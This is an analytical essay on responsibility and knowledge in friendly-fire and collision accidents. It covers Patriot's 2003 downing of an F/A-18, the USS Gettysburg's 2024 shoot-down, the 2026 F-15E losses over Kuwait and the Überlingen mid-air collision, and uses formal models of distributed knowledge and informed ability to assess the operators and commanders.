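The accounts disagree about what the false track was. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley and *Army of None*, the track was a ghost that matched no real object, and White's F/A-18 appeared separately on the radar as an aircraft, with its IFF working. The two interceptors flew to where the ghost should have been, switched on their own seekers and found White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) gives a third version from Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, who suspected that the computers had attached false targets to real aircraft. Riggs reports that none of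 the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be settled.

### An order to get ready

The launch rule is simple enough to write down. This is a reconstruction from the published descriptions of the system. Let *R* mean that the launchers are ready, *H* that the computer has classified a track as a hostile ballistic missile, *A* that the battery is in automatic mode for such missiles, and *C* that the crew authorise the shot:

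> Launch = *R* ∧ *H* ∧ (*A* ∨ *C*)

If *A* is false, the crew still decides whether to fire once the launchers are ready. On 2 April both *A* and *H* were true, which reduces the formula to Launch = *R*, so the order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. While the launchers were on standby, White was safe as long as nobody acted, but after they were made ready somebody had to intervene to keep him safe.

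Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Central Command's summary is less clear. NBC News quotes its finding that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and violated proper procedures in doing so, without naming the procedures. But Central Command also explains that the staff had to launch quickly, which suggests that they wanted to fire. Hawley's account is probably more reliable, since he studied the accident for the Army and discussed it with the investigators, but he does not quote the director.

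In Broersen's logic, the verdict depends on whether the director never learned the batteries' mode or learned it and forgot. If he never learned it, he did not knowingly launch anything, because he did not know that his order guaranteed a launch. If he learned it and forgot, a model with perfect recall still counts him as having fired knowingly. Most people would call the second case a lapse. To reach that verdict, an analyst has to use a model in which the director can forget, and no inquiry has published the evidence that would justify doing so.

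Echo Battery's crew were better placed to know the mode, since it was their own equipment, but they presumably did not know that the director only wanted to prepare. If they knew the mode and he knew his own intention, together they had distributed knowledge that the order would do something he did not want. "Prepare to engage, but hold fire" would have made his intention clear, and the crew would have known to leave automatic mode first. To anyone who understood the system, "bring your launchers to ready" sounded like permission to shoot.

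### Who could still cancel it

Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight in either mode, so those on the ground still had a chance to save White after the launch. An Army board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough evidence by then to terminate the engagement, and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias.

The evidence was probably the track's speed. Riggs says a crew could call up flight data showing whether a target was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors were launched before anyone checked. If the track was White's aircraft under the wrong symbol, as Central Command concluded, the data should have exposed the mistake. If it was a ghost, the computer had calculated a path that looked ballistic, and the speed might have looked ballistic too. The case for the reprimand therefore depends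 on whether the track was White's aircraft or a ghost, which is still disputed. With no recordings from the battalion, the board must have relied on witnesses and other units' data.

The case of White's wingman supports the board. The display at Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south, first showed the wingman's F/A-18 as an unknown aircraft and then as another ballistic missile. According to Riggs, Alpha's officers had an order to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman got home. They must have left their launchers on standby or taken them out of automatic mode, though Riggs does not report which. A battery's crew could therefore delay carrying out an order while they checked the data. But Alpha was much farther from the supposed missile and had more time than Echo's crew, who believed that they were the target and had only seconds.

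If the missile had been real, holding fire could have killed soldiers, and the battalion had been briefed to expect chemical warheads around Karbala. Switching to semi-automatic mode, making the launchers ready and checking the speed would have worked whether the target was a missile or an aircraft, but only if there was time for all three steps and the speed was enough to tell which it was. Neither the director nor Echo's crew could have counted on that. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, they lacked informed ability.

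The director also had less reason to hesitate than it seems in hindsight, because an interceptor fired at nothing would ordinarily just be wasted. To see the danger, the director would have had to realise both that the track might be false and that a missile that found no target might home in on a friendly aircraft nearby. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the Army's own investigators still could not explain why the missile homed in on White's aircraft.

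### What the first accident made knowable

The two main studies of the software treat the ghost track as something nobody could have foreseen. *Army of None* describes it as novel, with no earlier sign that Patriot might confuse aircraft with ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) blames most of Patriot's failures on the way the military buys software, but makes an exception for this one, which Ding thinks would have been hard to uncover during development.

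That may be true of the developers, but not of the army in the field by 2 April. A Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and an internal Army report quoted by Riggs concluded that sharing this experience could have reduced the problem. In Kuwait, Riggs watched his battalion's displays fill with false missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer wrote daily reports on the false tracks, which he said went to higher command. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, whose trainer could not reproduce the fault for practice.

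The Tornado's loss also showed that Patriot's misidentification of aircraft could be fatal. Hawley writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that, until then, users had been allowed to go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Nobody in command could believe this after 23 March. On 1 April, the day before White died, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that Patriot had identified two friendly aircraft as hostile and that crews were watching for more cases.

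Commanders changed the settings to guard against the mistake made in the Tornado shoot-down, but the new settings gave much less protection against the false ballistic missile detections that crews were reporting.

They could also have worked out how little a missile symbol was worth. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks, and Patriot crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles in the whole war. Taking 200 as the number of false tracks, for illustration, a symbol picked at random had about a 4% chance of being real. Suppose a second battery is 50 times as likely to report the same missile if it is real. Two independent reports would then raise the chance to about 70%:

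> 9/200 × 50 = 450/200, and 450/(450 + 200) ≈ 69%

The crews took agreement between batteries as confirmation. But if interference between the radars produced the false track, it could have put the track on both displays, so the second report added very little. Only someone who had studied the false tracks across several units could have warned the crews that agreement might not be confirmation, and the person best placed to do that was above the battalion.

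How much responsibility this moves up to commanders depends on which alternative they should have taken. Putting ballistic missiles in semi-automatic mode would have had a drawback, since crews might have reacted too slowly to a genuine attack. Under De Giacomo and colleagues' test, that drawback is an excuse. But commanders had chosen the two settings that now made "ready" mean "fire", and telling every tactical director so would have had no drawback. If they did not, they were inexcusably responsible for the omission, though a warning would not have helped a director who was going to forget it. The published accounts do not establish what the director had been told.

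### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The resulting study, Patriot Vigilance, covered both shoot-downs. Hawley's team read the boards' reports, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

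They traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without testing whether they could do it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the Army neither fully fixed this nor taught crews about it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. The remaining training was mostly drills, and crews who were good at them believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Inexperienced officers often held key positions in the battery and in the battalion command post, where the fatal order originated.

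Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do.

This battalion's behaviour fits Hawley's account only in part. Its soldiers had been arguing about false tracks for weeks, and Alpha's officers questioned the display on the same night. A day later, Echo's crew saw fifteen ballistic missiles at once. They had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but they held fire because they no longer trusted the system. People with the same training could doubt the system when they had time, or when they had just seen it fail. They lacked a quick and reliable way to check a track that looked genuine, which supports Hawley's complaint about expertise better than his complaint about blind trust.

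The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions from a review of Patriot's whole performance. It judged the defence against Iraqi missiles a substantial success but found three shortfalls. The first, poor IFF, helps explain the Tornado shoot-down but not White's, because his IFF was working. The second was that air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that Patriot was operated in a way designed for heavy missile attacks, although nearly everything in the air during the war was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control.

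White's death is difficult to reconcile with that recommendation, because there was already a human step between the false track and the launch, and that step released the missiles. Adding another would have helped only if the person taking it understood its effect and had something to check. Hawley doubts that training alone can provide this and calls it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system. His evidence includes a 2006 test of Patriot software written to correct the problems of 2003, in which simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft were still far too common.

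### Blame and its critics

Central Command released its summary on 10 December 2004, more than 20 months after the accident. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. This is hard to reconcile with the reprimand that Hawley describes, unless somebody rejected the Army board's recommendation. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had ordered a review of the findings, but the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. The lack of punishment is stranger than in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew had followed procedures, because here investigators found that soldiers had broken them.

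The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, acted faster. After White's death it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished. He told The Washington Post that he did not hold them responsible, and had earlier told Riggs that he feared low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical faults. He complained that the Army had never warned Navy and Air Force pilots that its radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. A warning might not have saved his son, who had already written home about avoiding Patriot batteries, but it would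 have given the other services a reason to demand safer routes or an earlier end to automatic firing.

Critics outside the family focused on the manufacturer and the Army. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told MIT Technology Review that Raytheon did not understand its own software well enough. Raytheon's spokesman responded by stressing problems outside Patriot itself, in identification and shared information. Postol told Riggs that if the Army knew about the false tracks, this "raises questions of negligence". Whether the Army was negligent depends largely on who read the battalion's daily reports before 2 April and what they did about them, but no published inquiry appears to have established either.

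## Later shoot-downs of friendly aircraft: the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no data link and only a slow radio relay to its headquarters. The US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* was much better connected when it shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier. Both airmen ejected and survived. About a minute later, a second missile narrowly missed another of the carrier's jets.

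The Navy released its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. Unlike the inquiries into the Tornado's loss, it found that the person who decided to fire had acted unreasonably.

### The return to the carrier

The cruiser's crew worked in the combat information center, where they supervised Aegis, an automated system that tracks aircraft and missiles and controls the ship's weapons. The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire, and there is no sign that Aegis fired by itself. But investigators thought the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

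The crew would normally have recognised a returning jet by its IFF reply or through Link 16, a military data network on which aircraft report their position and identity. Both had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members describing several kinds of intermittent IFF failure, including out-of-date returns and missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that replaced Mode 4. Nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command.

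The *Gettysburg*'s crew could also have worked out from the night's plan that jets were due back, but they had not helped plan the strikes. Members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The timeline below comes mainly from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Times are in GMT, though the local date in the Red Sea was already 22 December when the cruiser fired.

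| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The *Truman* launches strikes against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen |
| About 6 to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles; commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | The jets head back; a new watch takes over on the cruiser; its IFF malfunctions; it reduces its radar coverage so that a helicopter can land |
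| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The cruiser fires one missile at each of two jets |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The duty officer, called the battle watch captain, gives no order to cease fire |

A radar plane overhead might have filled the gap in the cruiser's coverage, but its radar was faulty too. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The new watch did not know the IFF had failed, and people on the ship believed every friendly aircraft had landed. They concluded that the contacts were Houthi cruise missiles.

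The first jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the second. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then saw the *Gettysburg* launch another missile. Their pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reports instead that the missile deactivated before impact. If someone on the cruiser disabled it, that was the only intervention that worked, but the aircrew's description fits an ordinary miss equally well. The cruiser also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

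The main accounts of the investigation do not state how long Hodges had before the first launch, which is the figure most needed to judge him. They time both launches only to the minute, so less than two minutes separated them. The second crew saw the first missile explode before the next launch, so the gap was at least as long as that missile's flight. A warning during this short gap could have protected the second jet if it reached someone who could stop the firing. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

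### Where the information was

Several people each knew something that would have helped the crew identify the jets.

| Who | What they knew | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircrews | They were friendly and coming in to land | The cruiser |
| The *Truman* | Which of its jets had yet to land | The cruiser's captain and new watch |
| Crew members who had seen the IFF fail | A missing reply might mean nothing | The cruiser's captain and new watch |
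| The new watch | Where the unknown contacts were | The *Truman* |
| The strike group's lawyer, from 11:25 | The supposed missile had friendly symbols on it | Anyone who could order a ceasefire |

The entry for the *Truman* is an inference, though a safe one, because a carrier's crew has to know which of its aircraft are still in the air.

Sharing information at the change of watch would have removed one reason to think the contacts were hostile, but it would not have identified them. The decisive moment came after the new watch had seen the contacts and before the cruiser launched its first missile. If the cruiser had given the carrier the contacts' positions, and the carrier had compared them with its list of jets still to land, the two ships could have identified the aircraft. By 11:25, when the lawyer saw the friendly symbols, it was probably too late to save the first jet but perhaps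 not the second.

The investigation similarly found that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. It also found that the admiral in command should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet.

In formal terms, the strike group had distributed knowledge that the contacts were friendly. But so does any group that includes the crew of a friendly aircraft, because the crew always know that they are friendly, even if nobody else could find out. The concept is useful in assigning responsibility only if it is limited to people who had a way to share what they knew, enough time to do so, and a reason to try. The crews of the *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* had a quick way to talk to each other, but the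 Patriot crew and the controller at Ali Al Salem did not.

Hodges also had a reason to ask, because he knew that the plan had changed. He told investigators that the reassignment of strike jets to air defence had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to object. He could have asked the carrier which jets were still out before accepting that all of them had landed.

A reconstructed model of Hodges's decision needs the same two histories as the Tornado case: one in which the contact is an incoming missile, and one in which it is a friendly aircraft whose IFF reply does not appear. As in that case, neither firing at once nor always holding fire is sure to work in both. Asking the carrier and then firing unless the contact is one of its jets works in both, if the answer is reliable and comes before the last safe moment to launch. The finding that people on watch had enough time suggests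 that the answer could have come soon enough, but that finding is about the strike group as a whole. Hodges had informed ability only if he could count on a quick and correct answer, and he may not have been able to, because Link 16 was failing and the two ships were giving aircrews conflicting information.

### Known or available

The investigation judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain and "neither reasonable nor prudent" (TWZ quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable").

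The word "available" makes this a demanding standard. In 2004 investigators applied a more lenient one to American pilots who had fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003. They found that the pilots had acted appropriately "based on the information they possessed at the time", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). A captain who believed that his IFF was working and that his own side's aircraft had landed might well have been cleared under that standard.

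A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that an unknown contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that a working IFF system fails to get a reply from 1% of friendly jets. A missile never replies. After an IFF check with no reply, the chance that the contact is a missile is:

> If the IFF is working: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%
>
> If the IFF is not working: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%

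On Chockler and Halpern's measure, a captain's degree of blame for the same shot is about 0.01 if he believes the IFF is working and 0.5 if he knows it isn't. It is close to 1 if he also has the carrier's list of jets still in the air.

Investigators seem to have judged the aircrews by what each crew knew. They found that the second crew would have been justified in ejecting, even though the missile was going to miss and ejecting would have destroyed a sound aircraft. This is consistent with how they judged Hodges, because the second crew could not have learned more in the few seconds they had. When a person cannot find out more, the information available is what that person already knows. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were nearly in this position, so the stricter standard would probably have cleared them too.

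The two standards give different answers for Hodges. The stricter one is fairer to apply to a captain than to most people, because a captain can order anyone on the ship to tell him what they know. But the investigation also found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". If they shared his false beliefs, asking them would not have helped, and the missing information was available only from other ships or from work done before that night.

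The investigation also covers that earlier work. One reason it gives is that Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency. Philosophers likewise trace culpable ignorance to an earlier failure to find something out. The verdict on the shot is therefore partly a verdict on the preceding days and weeks, though the investigation accepts that some of the earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control.

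This standard risks hindsight bias. Investigators assembled the "totality of information" over months, and nobody had all of it that night. A fair judgment of Hodges counts only what he could have obtained in time by doing his job properly. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly, but an outsider cannot check whether the investigators kept to that limit without knowing what those data points were and where they appeared.

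If the cruiser's captain had time to ask the carrier about the contact, De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility gives the same result the Navy reached, because asking would have been at least as good as firing, whatever the contact was. If asking would have meant losing the only chance to stop a real missile, the test excuses him.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is public about the loss of three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and its defence ministry had reported it before the Americans did, according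 to Jennings's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

"Air defences" could mean ground-based missile batteries or fighters, and CENTCOM did not specify the weapon. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) described reports in the Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine, both based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. According to the Journal's report, as quoted in The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, a single pilot launched three missiles. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ could not confirm this but thought the damage to one of the jets was consistent with an attack from the air.

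No inquiry into the cause appears to have published its findings by early December 2026. The US Congressional Research Service lists the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, as Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The listing confirms that friendly fire destroyed the aircraft, but not who fired or why.

Some commentators blamed automation anyway. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Patriot battery was most likely responsible and presented the incident as a warning about artificial intelligence in weapons, but conceded that the cause might never become public. Automation's part in the shoot-down is unproven. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot fired three times, and the accident may not have involved supervisory control.

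Video of the incident makes that version harder to understand. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* concluded that the jets were within visual range, and called this "bizarre". It was just after seven in the morning in Kuwait, so the pilot presumably had daylight to look at his targets, while the cruiser's crew had only symbols on a screen.

New Lines Magazine asked whether all three jets had failed to reply to IFF. If each transponder independently had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million times. A shared cause is much more plausible, such as wrong codes, a fault in the equipment sending the challenge, or a pilot who never sent one. Each of these would implicate different people, and nothing published so far is enough to tell them apart.

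In a later case from the same war, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. A full investigation is under way. Cunningham (2026) reports in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* that the Pentagon now intends to use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all such incidents.

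### Identification and training since 2003

In its 2005 report on Patriot, the Defense Science Board complained that a battery in the 2003 war could be cut off from everyone else. By 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* had a data network, a newer IFF mode and a carrier nearby, but these improvements created a different danger. The Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 knew they had no data link, but the *Gettysburg*'s crew thought their systems were working, so they took a missing reply as a sign of an enemy rather than a fault. They needed the kind of failure warning that a senior RAF officer had recommended for the Tornado's cockpit.

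Training had the same weakness as before the Iraq war. The strike group had planned to practise together at sea for ten days, but cut this to two because of a shortage of supply ships. The *Gettysburg* operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down. An official told investigators that the group had no chance to try something, see it fail and try another way, and just had to "move down the list". Hawley had made much the same complaint about Patriot drills.

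U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shoot-down to poor joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough to correct a mistake. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults, so the accident looks more like a failure of the crew than it does in the investigation.

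Senior officers accepted more of the blame than their predecessors had in 2003. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Accounts differ on why Hodges, his subordinate, left his post about a month after the shoot-down. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the report gives no reason for his departure. The Navy says it took action against the operators involved but refuses to describe it. Some of the aircrew were so angry about the apparent lack of accountability that accounts of the night reached social media before the investigation was published.

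The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. More than 30 of the Navy's surface ships had taken part in the same fighting, so other captains may have relied on identification equipment with the same fault.

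## The Überlingen collision: a controller and two crews with different information

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at 34,890 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev was taking 60 passengers, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, 69 on the Tupolev and the two pilots of the Boeing. The controller and both crews shared one radio frequency but acted on different information.

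Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. As he finished, collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their computer, so both aircraft descended. Either the controller's plan or the computers' plan would have kept them apart on its own.

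### One controller at two workstations

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), describes a control room that had lost most of its safeguards. Skyguide, the company that runs Swiss air traffic control, had two controllers on duty that night. When traffic thinned out, one of them went to rest in a lounge, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing how the system divided the airspace. Their work disabled the on-screen alert for converging aircraft, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody told the remaining controller it was off. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, with his consent, and the backup system had a fault.

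Then a delayed Airbus needed guiding into Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. The controller had to do this from a second workstation, on another frequency, so he rolled his chair between the two. He also tried seven times to phone the airport. The manual required undivided attention for an approach, so by Skyguide's own standard the work needed at least two controllers. Both of the controller's screens showed the Tupolev and the Boeing, but he did not notice that they were converging at the same altitude.

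| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 134 | The Tupolev's crew notice the Boeing on their display, about 27 nautical miles away |
| 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the Karlsruhe control centre in Germany |
| 103 | Last moment for a normal descent to preserve the required separation |
| 62 | The Boeing's copilot hands over control to go to the lavatory |
| 50 | Both aircraft's computers warn of nearby traffic |
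| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | He finishes; the computers command the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | He repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | The Boeing's computer commands a faster descent |
| About 20 | The controller wrongly places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right |
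| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio; the controller does not hear |
| 8 | The Tupolev's computer commands a faster climb |

Controllers in Karlsruhe tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The main lines were working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer three of Karlsruhe's calls.

### How the computers choose opposite directions

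Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance, height and closing speed. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, gives its basic measure of urgency:

> τ = distance ÷ closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS typically issues a traffic advisory when τ falls to 48 seconds. This is a warning to look for another aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The resolution advisories over Überlingen came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots:

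> 7.11 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds

The two computers exchange messages through the transponders so that one issues an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. They also avoid advisories that would make the flight paths cross. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher, so its advisory was to climb. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their advisories accurately.

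TCAS can reverse its advisories if a crew goes the wrong way, but only when the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two stayed within 100 feet of each other in height throughout their descent. Ladkin argues that this threshold was a fault in the system's requirements, since two aircraft closing at 700 knots while matching each other's height are about as clear a sign of danger as there could be. He seems to be right, since engineers had developed a change to the software before the accident, and in Eurocontrol's simulation it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

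TCAS sent nothing to the ground, so the controller depended on the crews to report their advisories. The Boeing's report was delayed, first because the captain was flying alone and then because the controller and the Tupolev were using the frequency. By the time the frequency was free, the copilot was back. Both pilots started the report at the same time, which garbled its opening, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus at the other workstation.

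The controller's radar did not help either, because it refreshed only every 12 seconds. The update 20 seconds before the collision showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within tolerance. The next update, 8 seconds before the collision, showed that the Boeing was descending, but by then the controller had seen the Tupolev going down, thought the problem was solved and turned to the Airbus.

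### What each of them knew

The following model reconstructs the collision with three agents, the controller and the two crews. Entries with "could" record information that was available but that the agent may not have noticed.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Boeing crew | Tupolev crew | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 to 50 | Has not noticed the conflict | Know of nothing unusual | Know that an aircraft is approaching from the left, and by 54 seconds that it is at their height | Two aircraft are converging at the same height |
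| 43 to 36 | Knows both are at 36,000 feet and wants the Tupolev lower | Know that traffic is near; captain could hear the instruction to the Tupolev | Know that traffic is at their height and the controller wants them to descend | The Tupolev will descend, so the Boeing should stay level |
| 36 to 29 | Learns nothing new | Know that their advisory is to descend | Know that their advisory is to climb | Both aircraft are starting to descend |
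| 29 to 13 | Sees the Tupolev descending | Could hear its crew accept the instruction, and see on their display that it is descending | Could see on their display that the Boeing is descending | Both are descending at the same height |
| 13 to 0 | Is dealing with the Airbus | Know that they have reported their descent | Could hear that report | The same, with almost no time to act |

The controller and the two crews knew even less about what the others knew. Until the controller spoke, the Tupolev's crew could not tell whether he had noticed the Boeing. His mention of crossing traffic showed that he had, but they still did not know whether the Boeing's crew had noticed them. The Boeing's captain could have learned from the same message that the controller was handling the conflict. The BFU thinks he probably did not take it in, because his own advisory came as the message ended.

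From 36 seconds before the collision, a crew who understood TCAS could infer that the other crew had the opposite advisory, but not that they would obey it. The controller did not know about any advisories, and the Tupolev's crew had reason to realise this, because they had not told him. The instructor, who was in command and handling the radio, acknowledged the controller's second instruction at 25 seconds without mentioning the advisory to climb. Standard radio phrases did not cover a crew who had an advisory and were not following it. At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew may have thought that their report had reached the controller, but nobody acknowledged it.

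So the three had distributed knowledge of the danger for more than half a minute, and a few words on the radio could have made it common knowledge. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the two crews are jointly to blame, because their pooled information identified a pair of manoeuvres that would work. This is less strange than blaming the nurse and the technician, since the crews did share a channel, but they had only seconds to use it and the controller was talking during several of those. Karlsruhe's controllers knew of the conflict two minutes ahead but had no working channel. Rules kept them from calling the aircraft directly on the emergency frequency, and the BFU doubted that either crew was listening to it.

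### Whether either crew could have ensured separation

This section treats each crew as choosing only among climbing, staying level and descending from the moment of the advisories. It leaves out turns, which TCAS never commands and which neither crew could have judged safely by eye at night.

| | Tupolev climbs | Tupolev stays level | Tupolev descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boeing climbs** | Danger | Separated | Separated |
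| **Boeing stays level** | Separated | Danger | Separated |
| **Boeing descends** | Separated | Separated | Danger |

Every row and every column of the table contains a danger, so neither crew could have ensured separation on its own. Together they could have done it in six ways. TCAS selected the one at the bottom left, with the Boeing descending and the Tupolev climbing. The controller selected the one in the middle of the right-hand column, with the Boeing staying level and the Tupolev descending. The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended, which is the bottom-right cell.

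"Danger" means that a collision is possible but not certain. The Tupolev sheared off roughly 6 metres of the Boeing's tail fin, so the Boeing would probably have passed underneath if it had been about that much lower. In the last two seconds, the Boeing's captain pushed his controls fully forward and the Tupolev's pilot pulled his back, as the advisories required.

Informed ability is less demanding because it covers only the possibilities a crew cannot rule out. The Tupolev's crew had heard no instruction to the Boeing. They could expect it either to stay level or to follow an advisory opposite to their own, and climbing was safe in both cases. So they had informed ability when the advisory sounded, provided they knew that TCAS coordinates its commands. The BFU's possible explanations for the instructor's decision include ignorance of this coordination, high expectations of controllers and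 reservations about TCAS. He had passed a course on the system but had never practised with it in a simulator. The verdict on him depends on whether he knew how TCAS worked, which the cockpit recording does not reveal.

With hindsight, the Boeing's captain could have prevented the collision by staying level, since the Tupolev was going to either climb or descend. But he could not count on the other aircraft doing either. It might have stayed level and hit him if its crew were slow to react or it had no TCAS. No option was sure to work, and he chose the one his training prescribed.

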